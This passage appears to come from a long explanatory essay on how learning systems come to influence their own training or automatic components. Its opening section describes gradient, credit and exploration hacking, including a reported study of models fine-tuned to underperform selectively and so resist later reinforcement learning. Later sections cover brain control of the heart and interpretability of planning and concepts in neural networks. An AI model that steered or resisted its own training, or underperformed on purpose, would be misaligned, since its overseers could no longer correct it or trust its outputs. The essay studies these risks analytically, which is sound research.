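The learners in these experiments have no knowledge of how their training works. Gradient hacking is a more speculative case, in which a model does have such knowledge. Richard Ngo's post *Gradient hacking* defines it by two conditions: the model has knowledge about how its training could go that the training algorithm doesn't use when choosing updates, and the model uses that knowledge to influence its training in the medium term. The influence counts even if later training removes its effects.

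Ngo later renamed the whole category "credit hacking," after the problem of credit assignment. "Exploration hacking" covers cases where a model influences its training through the actions it tries. He now reserves "gradient hacking" for cases that exploit gradient descent itself. Credit hacking also includes other possibilities, such as several models coordinating to affect what each learns.

The definition is very broad, as Ngo acknowledges. A model might know that taking over a data centre would bring it a high reward, but never do so because it has learned to obey people. Training would then never reinforce the takeover, so the model's knowledge would have affected what it learns. The original definition would count this as gradient hacking, even though the model is only acting on a goal that its designers wanted. Ngo doubts that the category will prove very useful, partly because he expects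 more capable models to act increasingly on general reasoning that training algorithms don't take into account.

#### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the learner tries. In the warehouse, the expected reward was 30 + 25*p*, where *p* is the probability of taking the cold-store route. Training usually changes *p* by adjusting a weight, and in a common arrangement the slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight is 25*p*(1 − *p*). This slope is 6.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 250 times smaller when *p* is 0.001, so the planner could take a very long time to learn the cold-store route even though it is much better.

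If the planner happens to start with a low *p*, this is ordinary bad luck. It is exploration hacking only if the planner avoids the route because of how training would change it if it tried that route. Similarly, people who think they might come to enjoy gambling too much sometimes stay out of casinos so that they never have a win that would encourage the habit.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that language models deliberately fine-tuned to underperform selectively could resist later reinforcement learning. It also reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration when they have enough information about their training. The first result shows that the behaviour can work once a model has it, but not that ordinary training would produce it. The second shows only that models can reason about suppressing exploration, which is weaker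 evidence than a change in what they learn.

#### Would gradient descent remove it?

Gradient hacking in the narrower sense faces a strong objection. If part of a network raises the loss to protect its own goal, the loss also has a gradient with respect to the weights that produce this behaviour, so gradient descent will change them.

Suppose a weight *g* controls how strongly such a part acts, and the loss is *L*₀ + 0.2*g*, where *L*₀ is the loss without the part. If *g* starts at 1 and each training step lowers it by 0.1 times the slope, it falls by 0.02 per step and reaches zero after 50 steps. This happens even if the part contains a sophisticated plan for surviving training, because the calculation uses only the part's effect on the loss. The reward reinforced the cold-door detour, but this behaviour would have to persist despite training that weakens it.

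One reply is that the responsible weights may also help with other tasks. If the same *g* carried general reasoning that lowered the loss on those tasks by 0.5, the net slope would be −0.3 and training would increase *g*. Ngo similarly suggests that a decision to influence training might depend on general reasoning and knowledge of the world, which training would tend to preserve, so the decision could have a large effect on other weights before training removed it. But a real network has many weights, and some of them probably determine when it uses its reasoning to influence training. Training could change those weights and leave the reasoning intact.

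Another possibility is that the model holds training at a local optimum, a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a larger change would lower it. Ngo doubts that a model could create one. He thinks local optima are rare because networks have so many weights that some small change nearly always lowers the loss. Without a local optimum, he expects gradient descent to eventually change the responsible weights enough to stop the behaviour. He still thinks a model might steer its training for a while, especially where a small early change has large later effects. He disagrees with Evan Hubinger, who described the classic example of gradient hacking, mainly about whether a model can create new local optima.

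A learned subsystem could steer training even though the loss for each setting of the weights is fixed before training begins. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the loss as a function of the weights, with all the training data already included, and considers an agent inside a larger network that shapes this function so that reducing the network's loss also serves the agent's own objective. The agent is part of the computation that determines the loss, so it could affect which weight changes lower the loss without altering the function during training.

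Gradient hacking remains a thought experiment. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long discussion in which participants tried to construct an example by hand. They found no good example and couldn't prove that none exists. Their failure is some evidence that gradient hacking is difficult, though a trained network might contain mechanisms that people wouldn't think to build.

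The objection from gradient descent is weaker when the loss function isn't fixed. Ngo suggests these effects could be much stronger in some cases, such as when a model generates some of its own later training data. Such a model can change what training will reward, as the shop's forecast changed its later orders. An outer loop also weakens the objection, as when one preserved the trick in Krueger and colleagues' prediction task. This wasn't gradient hacking, because those learners had no knowledge of their training, but it shows that a behaviour can survive pressure from gradient descent if another part of the training process favours it.

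Ngo also suggests an analogy with classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one event with another that follows it. A person could choose to do one thing just before another, and so learn an association they wouldn't have learned if the two had been far apart. A commenter objected that conditioning requires surprise. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, it learns little about the sound because it already expects the food. Someone who deliberately causes the second event would expect it too, so they might learn nothing. The commenter had found no study that tested this directly, and another reader doubted that surprise was necessary.

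## Learned control of automatic functions in the brain and body

Cells in the heart produce its rhythm without signals from the brain. Sympathetic nerves speed the rhythm up, and the vagus nerve slows it down. Both belong to the autonomic nervous system, which also regulates sweating, digestion and the width of the blood vessels. People can learn to influence several of these functions, but researchers have found it hard to establish how they do it.

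### Three ways to raise the heart rate

A person who wants a faster pulse could breathe quickly, imagine danger, or raise it without doing either, as they would lift a finger. Fast breathing is indirect control because it works through muscles that the brain already controls. The last method would be direct control, if anyone can do it.

Imagining danger is harder to classify. The person deliberately pictures a scene to produce a reaction that they can't produce at will. If a thought counts as an output, this is indirect control too. But no muscle has to move, so an experimenter who recorded only muscles would probably call the control direct.

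An experimenter can test whether someone controls their pulse directly or through another output, such as breathing, by holding that output constant. Suppose someone can raise their pulse from 70 to 85 beats a minute when they breathe as they like, but only to 73 when they breathe in time with a metronome. If the effects simply add up, 12 of the 15 extra beats depended on breathing. The other three didn't, but they might depend on tensing the legs. The strength of a claim of direct control therefore depends on which outputs the experimenter held constant.

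### Paths from the cortex to the organs

The brainstem maintains the automatic rhythm of breathing, but the motor cortex can send commands down the spinal cord to the nerve cells that drive the breathing muscles. A person who uses this route controls the muscles without necessarily changing the automatic component in the brainstem. Other paths act on the brainstem itself. Researchers at the Salk Institute (2024) identified one in mice that slows breathing. It runs to the brainstem from the cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain.

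The cortex also has paths to organs that people don't control voluntarily. The adrenal medulla, the inner part of the glands above the kidneys, releases adrenaline during stress. Dum, Levinthal and Strick (2016), in *Motor, cognitive, and affective areas of the cerebral cortex*, looked for the parts of the primate cortex that connect to it. They used rabies virus, which passes from an infected neuron to the neurons that send signals to it, and so spreads from the adrenal medulla back along chains of neurons to the cortex. The virus reached many cortical areas. Other researchers had expected one or perhaps two to control the adrenal medulla, according to the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute.

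The largest influence on the adrenal medulla came from motor areas. A follow-up paper, *The mind–body problem* (Dum, Levinthal and Strick, 2019), sorted the areas found in monkeys into three networks, involved respectively in movement, cognition and emotion. The movement network included all seven motor areas of the frontal lobe. The areas that prepare and carry out a sprint therefore also have a path to this gland, which helps the body cope with the exertion.

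This kind of tracing shows that a coupling exists, but not how strong it is or whether an animal can learn to use it. Stimulation gives evidence about strength. The preprint *A prefrontal cortex-hypothalamus circuit for heart rate control in non-human primates* (Xu, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that electrically stimulating one small area of a monkey's prefrontal cortex quickly slowed its heart. Inactivating that area had the opposite effect, as did inactivating its connections to the hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem that helps regulate hunger, temperature and stress. Stimulating the hypothalamus directly slowed the heart more quickly and strongly, whatever the monkey's internal state, while the effect of stimulating the cortex depended on that state. The cortex's influence over the heart therefore seems real but conditional. Because an electrode supplied the stimulation,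 the result leaves open whether a monkey could learn to produce the same effect for a reward.

### Paralysed rats and visceral learning

Psychologists long distinguished classical conditioning from instrumental learning, in which an animal repeats whatever brings a reward. Many believed that skeletal muscles could learn in both ways, but the heart, gut and glands only by classical conditioning. In the 1960s the psychologist Neal Miller set out to show that these organs could also learn from reward. This kind of learning became known as visceral learning.

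Rewarding an ordinary rat for a fast heartbeat would have proved little, because the rat could raise its heart rate by struggling, and rats can't be instructed to keep still and breathe evenly. Miller and his colleague Leo DiCara therefore used curare, a drug that stops nerve signals from reaching the skeletal muscles. The heart keeps beating, but the animal can't move and needs a ventilator to breathe. In terms of the metronome example, curare holds every muscular output constant at once.

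Miller and DiCara rewarded paralysed rats, which could not eat, by electrically stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system. They rewarded some rats for a faster heartbeat and others for a slower one. Any direct effect of the stimulation on the heart should have changed both groups' heart rates in the same direction. In 1967 they reported that heart rates had risen by about 20 per cent in the rats rewarded for a faster heartbeat and fallen by about 20 per cent in those rewarded for a slower one.

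Curare prevents movement but doesn't stop the brain from trying to move, so a paralysed rat could have learned to issue commands for running, which might have raised its heart rate without reaching its muscles. The paths that Dum and colleagues later traced from the motor areas make this more plausible. Miller and DiCara had a partial answer to this objection. In another experiment, they rewarded rats for a difference in blood flow between their two ears and reported that the rats learned to produce it, whereas an attempt to run would presumably have affected both ears in much the same way.

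By 1974, Miller and Barry Dworkin were writing that the effect had shrunk over successive experiments and that they were having difficulty reproducing it. Researchers suspected the way they prepared the rats, since how they gave the curare, and even how they handled the rat beforehand, could strongly affect its heart rate. Some argued that curare also blocked much of the vagus nerve's effect on the heart. In that case, the paralysed rats would have lost their main means of slowing their hearts, which would make the original 20 per cent decrease harder to explain.

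In *Failure to Replicate Visceral Learning in the Acute Curarized Rat Preparation* (1986), Dworkin and Miller reported that they could not replicate the original experiments, despite extensive attempts with a better-controlled preparation, and that visceral learning remained unproven. Miller had co-authored the original claim, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the negative result.

The failure doesn't prove that direct control is impossible. A paralysed rat on a ventilator is in a very abnormal state and may learn poorly as a result. But the 1960s experiments had been the main evidence that reward could affect the heart without help from the muscles. The result from the rats' ears, which had made general effort an unlikely explanation, also came from paralysed rats.

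### Slowing the heart without paralysis

A much larger effect has since been found in freely moving rats. In *Top-down brain circuits for operant bradycardia*, Yoshimoto, Morikawa and colleagues (2024) gave rats information about their own heartbeat (biofeedback) by stimulating the part of the cortex that normally processes touch from the whiskers. The stimulation became more rapid as the heart rate approached a target. When the rat reached the target, they stimulated the medial forebrain bundle as a reward. After ten rewards, they set a lower target.

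The rats' heart rates fell within half an hour. After five days of three-hour sessions, they had fallen from 450 beats a minute at rest to around 200, according to the University of Tokyo's press release for the study, *心拍数を意図的にコントロールする神経メカニズム* (2024). The lower rate lasted at least ten days after training ended.

Yoshimoto and colleagues also traced much of the path from the cortex to the heart. Inactivating neurons that run from the cingulate cortex to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, prevented the slowing. Stimulating the same connection about seven times a second slowed the heart without biofeedback. The path continues from the thalamus through the hypothalamus to brainstem neurons that act on the heart via the vagus nerve.

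These experiments provide a causal path, a reward and training that responded to the reward, so they are good evidence of leverage. They are weaker evidence of direct control, because the rats were breathing for themselves and could have learned to breathe differently. Keeping still is a less likely explanation, because the starting rate was already a resting rate and the rats moved around a test maze as much after training as before. To rule out breathing, experimenters would have to control it, perhaps with a ventilator, and would then face some of Miller's old problems. The result also can't support the findings from the 1960s, since those depended on paralysis.

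People can describe how they control an automatic function. In *Volitional Control of Autonomic Arousal*, Critchley, Melmed and colleagues (2002) scanned the brains of 17 volunteers who were trying to reduce the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. A picture of a thermometer showed their progress, and they had up to two minutes to bring its column down to the bulb. Afterwards the volunteers reported that they had relaxed their muscles, kept still and deliberately tried to feel calm, so by their own account most of the control was indirect.

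In some trials Critchley and colleagues added random movement to the thermometer or made it more sensitive. People relaxed more slowly with the sensitive display, and the random movement seemed to slow them too, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. When the display was both noisy and sensitive, they didn't relax significantly. Good feedback seems to matter, but a confusing display might also have made people anxious, which would make them sweat more. The scans showed activity across a wide network during the task, including the cingulate cortex, hypothalamus and brainstem, but they can't show which of these areas caused the relaxation.

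Hearts are harder to control than hands, perhaps partly because people get less feedback from them. People can see and feel where their fingers are, but most have only a vague sense of their heartbeat. The Social Intelligence Group's *Voluntary Control Over the Internal Body* proposes that people control their organs the same way they control their limbs, by anticipating the sensations an action will produce. Organs would then be harder to control because the sensations from inside the body are poorer. The group presents this as a hypothesis to test with biofeedback training.

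### Rewarding a single neuron

Researchers have had more consistent success using rewards to change the activity of neurons in the cortex. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz recorded one neuron at a time in the motor cortex of awake monkeys and delivered a food pellet when the neuron fired rapidly. The monkeys usually also saw or heard a signal that tracked the firing rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the activity of a newly chosen neuron by 50 to 500 per cent.

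The monkey may simply have learned a movement. Neurons in the motor cortex normally fire when a monkey moves, so a monkey that learned to flex its elbow for food might also make the neuron fire. Fetz and Wyler (1973) did find that visible movements often accompanied the rewarded bursts of firing, and that the bursts were often correlated with electrical activity in the muscles of the opposite limb.

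In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity* (1971), Fetz and Finocchio tested the connection between neural and muscular activity. They held a monkey's arm in a cast and recorded a neuron together with four arm muscles. In some sessions the monkey earned a reward only if the neuron fired while the muscles stayed quiet. Under this rule, the neuron could fire without activity in a muscle that had been active with it under several conditions. In lecture slides on the wider findings, Fetz reports that monkeys could control most motor cortex neurons within minutes, that the accompanying movements became more specific or disappeared, and that some neurons fired without any movement.

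Later experiments tested how specific the control was. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), two monkeys learned to control a neuron on one side of the brain while experimenters recorded another on the opposite side. The activity of both neurons changed when the task began, perhaps because the monkey became more alert. But as the monkey gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no significant further change. Control also seems common, although not universal. Eaton et al. (2016) rewarded neural activity with brain stimulation and raised the activity of 48 out of 58 neurons in a controlled setting.

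These experiments succeeded at what Miller and DiCara had attempted, in the sense that reward changed a chosen signal while the experimenters held the most obvious alternative pathway constant. But a neuron in the motor cortex belongs to the system that learns voluntary movement, so it isn't an automatic component, though Fetz connected it to food in a new way. His results show how finely reward can shape the brain's own commands, but not that those commands can reach the heart.

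### How the brain could find the right neuron

A monkey doesn't know which neuron the experimenter has chosen, so its brain has to solve the credit assignment problem. Dopamine and similar chemicals broadcast a reward signal to large groups of neurons. Suppose a task requires four neurons to become more active and four others to become less active. If each neuron changed in a random direction, all eight would change correctly only once in 256 attempts on average. A broadcast signal could still reward partial successes, but learning would be slow.

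In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (*Nature*, February 2026), Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT looked for more specific signals. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mice had to increase the activity of one group of these neurons and reduce that of the other. They learned to do this within a week, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*.

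The researchers also recorded from the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. During learning, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals, matching the direction in which each group had to change. When the researchers disrupted these signals, the mice failed to learn, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex, though it comes from one task with a few neurons. The experiment also doesn't establish how the brain determines which signal each neuron should receive, so the resemblance to gradient descent is suggestive but incomplete.

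Learning can also make use of brain activity without changing it. Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, asked 18 people to choose between two gambles. One paid off with a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but which was which depended on the person's own brain activity a few seconds earlier. A computer program sorted that activity into two classes, and nobody told the participants about it. If someone picks the better gamble with probability *p*, their chance of a reward is

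0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

In the first session, the participants chose the better gamble 52.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. In the second, they chose it 53.9 per cent of the time, which was significantly better. This raised their chance of a reward from 50 to about 52.3 per cent, a gain of less than one yen per trial at 30 yen a reward. In a third session, dots on a screen gradually revealed the hidden state, and they chose the better gamble 71.2 per cent of the time. On this evidence, the unconscious effect is real but very small, though the sample was only 18 people.

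Cortese and colleagues checked whether participants had learned to keep their brains in one state, which would have made the choice easy. They seem not to have, because the balance between the two states was uneven but stayed steady over time. The participants had learned to let a hidden state influence their choices, but not to control it. The equivalent in the delivery robot would be a planner whose route came to depend on the motor's temperature, even though it had no thermometer. Here the component influences the planner, which is the reverse of leverage, but a planner that could track a component's state could presumably learn to change that state more easily.

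### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes has a theory of how learned thoughts affect innate reactions. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, and its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, genes specify most of its circuits, which carry out innate reactions and send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

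This division makes it hard for the hardwired part of the brain to use what the learned part represents. Mice, for example, have an innate reaction to an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Byrnes argues that the genes couldn't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own way of representing shapes, so the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent this one. The hardwired part therefore needs its own, simpler visual system. That system explains how a mouse reacts to a bird it can see, but not how a person's heart can race at the thought of tomorrow's exam, since nothing in the brainstem represents exams.

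Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect the learned and hardwired parts of the brain. Each learns to predict one signal from the hardwired part, such as the one that raises the heart rate, and can use any activity in the cortex to do so. If a pattern of thought has often come just before the heart-rate signal, the predictor learns to respond to that pattern. The hardwired part can then act on the prediction before the event that would normally trigger the signal. On this account, imagining danger raises the heart rate because it activates some of the same patterns as real danger. A person can therefore control the automatic reaction indirectly, by thinking.

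The hardwired part can also override the predictor when its own information disagrees. Let *v* be the predicted strength of a reaction, and let *r* be the strength that the hardwired part finally settles on. A simple learning rule changes the prediction after each occasion by a tenth of the error:

*v* → *v* + 0.1(*r* − *v*).

If someone repeatedly imagines danger and the hardwired part overrides the prediction each time, *r* is 0. A prediction that started at 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten attempts, and imagining danger stops triggering the reaction. But when the hardwired part uses the prediction, *r* equals the prediction *v*, so the error is zero. The prediction then doesn't change, and imagining danger can keep triggering the reaction indefinitely. Learned control of an innate reaction would therefore last only where the hardwired part has no independent information, or doesn't use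 it.

An experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013) fits the idea of an override. Rats learned that a lever came before a squirt of extremely salty water, and they avoided it. The researchers then gave them drugs that caused severe salt hunger, which the rats had never experienced. When the rats next saw the lever, they approached it eagerly, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. A stored judgement that the lever was bad can't explain this. Byrnes proposes that the lever still predicted salt, and that the hardwired part now responded positively to that prediction. But a rat that worked out the value of salt afresh from its learned knowledge and present state might do the same, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

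The theory is a hypothesis, and Byrnes distinguishes his views from any consensus in neuroscience. One likely objection is that it resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a reptilian brain, an emotional brain and a thinking brain evolved one on top of another. Byrnes agrees that this theory was wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. He replies that he divides the brain into circuits that learn and circuits that don't, and that both kinds have existed together for at least half a billion years. This answers the evolutionary objection, but he still has to show that the brain divides as neatly as he proposes.

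Evidence from the spinal cord suggests that a hardwired component can also learn. The H-reflex, an electrically triggered relative of the knee jerk, is automatic by almost any definition, and its circuit lies in the spinal cord. *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* reviews earlier work in which experimenters used rewards to change the reflex's strength in rats and people. In 1989, Jonathan Wolpaw and Chong Lee found that the change remained in monkeys even after they cut the connection between the brain and the reflex circuit. Training had therefore changed the automatic component itself, although Byrnes could treat this as a minor adjustment in a mostly innate circuit.

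The paths from the cortex that Xu and colleagues and Yoshimoto and colleagues describe pass through the hypothalamus, as one would expect from the theory. But neither result shows that the hypothalamus evaluates the signals it receives instead of just relaying them. The theory would be easier to test if it specified when the hardwired part overrides a prediction and when it accepts one.

### Paths that evolution may have kept

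The brain provides good evidence that a learning system can acquire influence over automatic functions, but it is less clear that this influence is ever unintended. Natural selection could easily have kept a path from the cortex to the adrenal glands because its effects were useful, which would make the path part of the intended interface in the sense proposed earlier. For example, a runner's muscles need more blood almost as soon as a race begins, so a body that prepares while the brain is still planning the movement has an advantage over one that waits for its sensors to detect a shortage.

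In *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference*, Fermin, Friston and Yamawaki (2022) develop a similar idea about the insula, a region of cortex that receives signals from the organs. They ask why the cortex represents the organs when the brainstem and hypothalamus can make all the adjustments needed for survival. They suggest that the brain learns bodily responses together with the actions they support, as when blood pressure and heart rate rise for the day's activity and fall for sleep. This plausible benefit makes it risky to assume that top-down access to an organ is an accident, though the paper is an opinion piece and a plausible benefit is not evidence that selection acted on it.

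The path from a rat's cingulate cortex to its heart may well have evolved, though not so that the rat could halve its heart rate in return for electrical stimulation of its brain. The definition of unintended leverage concerns the path, not the purpose, so the rats' control of their heart rate is best described simply as leverage. One automatic function can also respond when another weakens. The trained rats produced more red blood cells, which the researchers interpret as compensation for weaker circulation.

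The brain-computer interface is closer to the delivery robot in one way, because no mouse ancestor had a path from ten chosen neurons through a computer to sugar water. Mice still learned to use it in a week. But the experimenters built that path on purpose, and the neurons at its start were part of the learning system.

Swimmers provide a closer match. The urge to breathe depends mainly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which normally rises as oxygen runs out. Some swimmers learn to breathe fast and deeply before a dive because they can then stay under for longer. This removes a lot of carbon dioxide but adds very little oxygen, since the blood is already almost full of it. The brainstem responds to carbon dioxide as usual, so the urge to breathe comes late, and a swimmer can lose consciousness before feeling it. As with the chilled temperature sensor, the learned behaviour changes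 the reading without changing the danger it normally tracks. The swimmer influences the brainstem only indirectly, by deliberately changing how they breathe.

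## Planning and automatic processing inside neural networks

Wolpaw and Lee could study a monkey's reflex separately because they could cut its connection to the brain, but a trained neural network has no obvious place to make such a cut. Engineers choose its layers and training procedure, but training determines what the layers do. If part of a network plans and other parts run automatically, researchers have to find the boundary in the activations and then show that it affects the network's behaviour.

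### A planner in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. Agents that plan usually use an explicit world model. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that had no such model but played Sokoban very well, and played better with extra computing time. This looked like planning, though a large collection of learned habits might also have produced it.

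In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of a model-free agent as it played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates those sequences by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

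The researchers began with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe chose among four directions and "never". The correct answers depended on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished playing. Probes given the agent's 32 activations for a square did far better than probes given the board itself. Each activation probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers, so it was unlikely to be computing the plan itself.

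Reading the probes on every square produces a map of arrows. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, arrows extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. Sometimes a short route appears, proves impossible and is replaced by a longer one. These are selected examples, but an average over 1,000 games supports them. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the map predicted its later moves more accurately with further updates.

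A map that predicts the agent's moves could still be a by-product of whatever really chooses them, so the researchers altered it. Each of a probe's answers has its own list of 32 weights, *w*. Adding *w* to the activations *g* at a square,

*g* → *g* + *w*,

pushes the agent's representation of that square towards that answer. They built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They then added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. They tested 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and repeated the tests with random vectors of similar size.

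| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, presumably because any large disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it. Their success varied greatly between sets of vectors, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is therefore very strong for the agent's own route but weaker for the box's route in the first layer.

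Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well, which suggests that the two are linked. They also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small Pac-Man game. But the main agent stores separate numbers for every square, which makes a plan made of squares easy to store and find. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

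Training can therefore produce a planner that nobody designed. The Sokoban study didn't include a search for automatic components that this planner might influence, and the best evidence about such components comes from language models.

### The Jacobian lens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After its last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the activations into a score for every token, and the model usually produces one with a high score. Activations in earlier layers aren't yet in a form this table can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic translate them with a method called the Jacobian lens.

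Let *h*ₗ,ₜ be the activations at layer *l* and token position *t*. A small change in them alters the final layer's activations, both at that position and at later ones. For small enough changes the effect is proportional to the change. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how far each final activation moves for a unit change in each earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 passages of text, then averaged over the passages, the positions *t* and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards:

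*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)].

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average, rescale the result and apply the model's usual table of weights, *W*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

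A hypothetical example shows why they average over passages. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score of "lemon" by 5 in one of 1,000 passages, a shopping list, and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is 0.005. A change in another direction raises the score by 0.5 in every passage, so its average effect is 0.5. In the shopping list alone, the first direction has ten times the effect of the second, but the lens associates "lemon" with the second because its average effect is larger. The lens therefore finds what the model is generally disposed to output rather than what a single context elicits.

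The method gives every token a direction in each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of nonnegative multiples of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. For example, three arrows spaced evenly around a point on a sheet of paper can reach anywhere on the sheet if two may be scaled and added together, but they can reach only three lines if each must be used alone.

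The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. In the first third of the layers, the lens mostly produces noise. Between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network, it shows abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. After that, it mostly shows the next token. The logit lens, an older method that applies *W* without the correction *J*, finds much of the same content in later layers but misses a good deal in earlier ones.

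### What depends on the J-space

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal. The token "spider" appears in the lens partway through the network, though it is not in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activations without changing anything else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

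Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers. This is evidence that the animal swap did not work merely because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also built a representation of each hidden concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value. So most of the remainder's smaller effect also went through the J-space.

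The model handles routine tasks differently. In the earlier example, a swap made the model name a Spanish passage's language as French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Another test used passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue one, the model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, the count was available for every task but went through the J-space only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

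Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors, sparing those for tokens that the model was already likely to produce next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and scored close to normal at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical, and finding answers in a given passage. But it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

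Without the J-space, most of the model's predictions on ordinary text changed relatively little. Those that did change tended to depend on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. In those cases, it wrote a plausible but generic continuation. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

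The division isn't simply between reasoning and facts or grammar. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results, but suppressing the J-space badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. The line-breaking result is more informative because continuing a text is routine for a language model by any definition.

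### Holding a concept and suppressing one

People can think about one thing while doing another. To look for something similar in Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". It copied the sentence, and partway through "crookedly" the strongest token in the lens was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such instructions, the relevant tokens almost never appeared.

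But an instruction to concentrate on something also mentions it. In a further test, just mentioning the concept or the sum put it in the J-space on most trials. Asking the model to focus on it added only a little, so much of the apparent control is priming. Better evidence of control is that the concept appeared much less often when the model was told the concept was irrelevant to the task than when it was only mentioned.

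Telling the model "Do not think about" a concept left it in the J-space about as often as mentioning it did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In another set of trials with 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93 per cent of cases where the model was told not to think about the concept, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent. In the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure. They didn't test whether the failure caused these words, and they point out that the instruction itself could have produced them.

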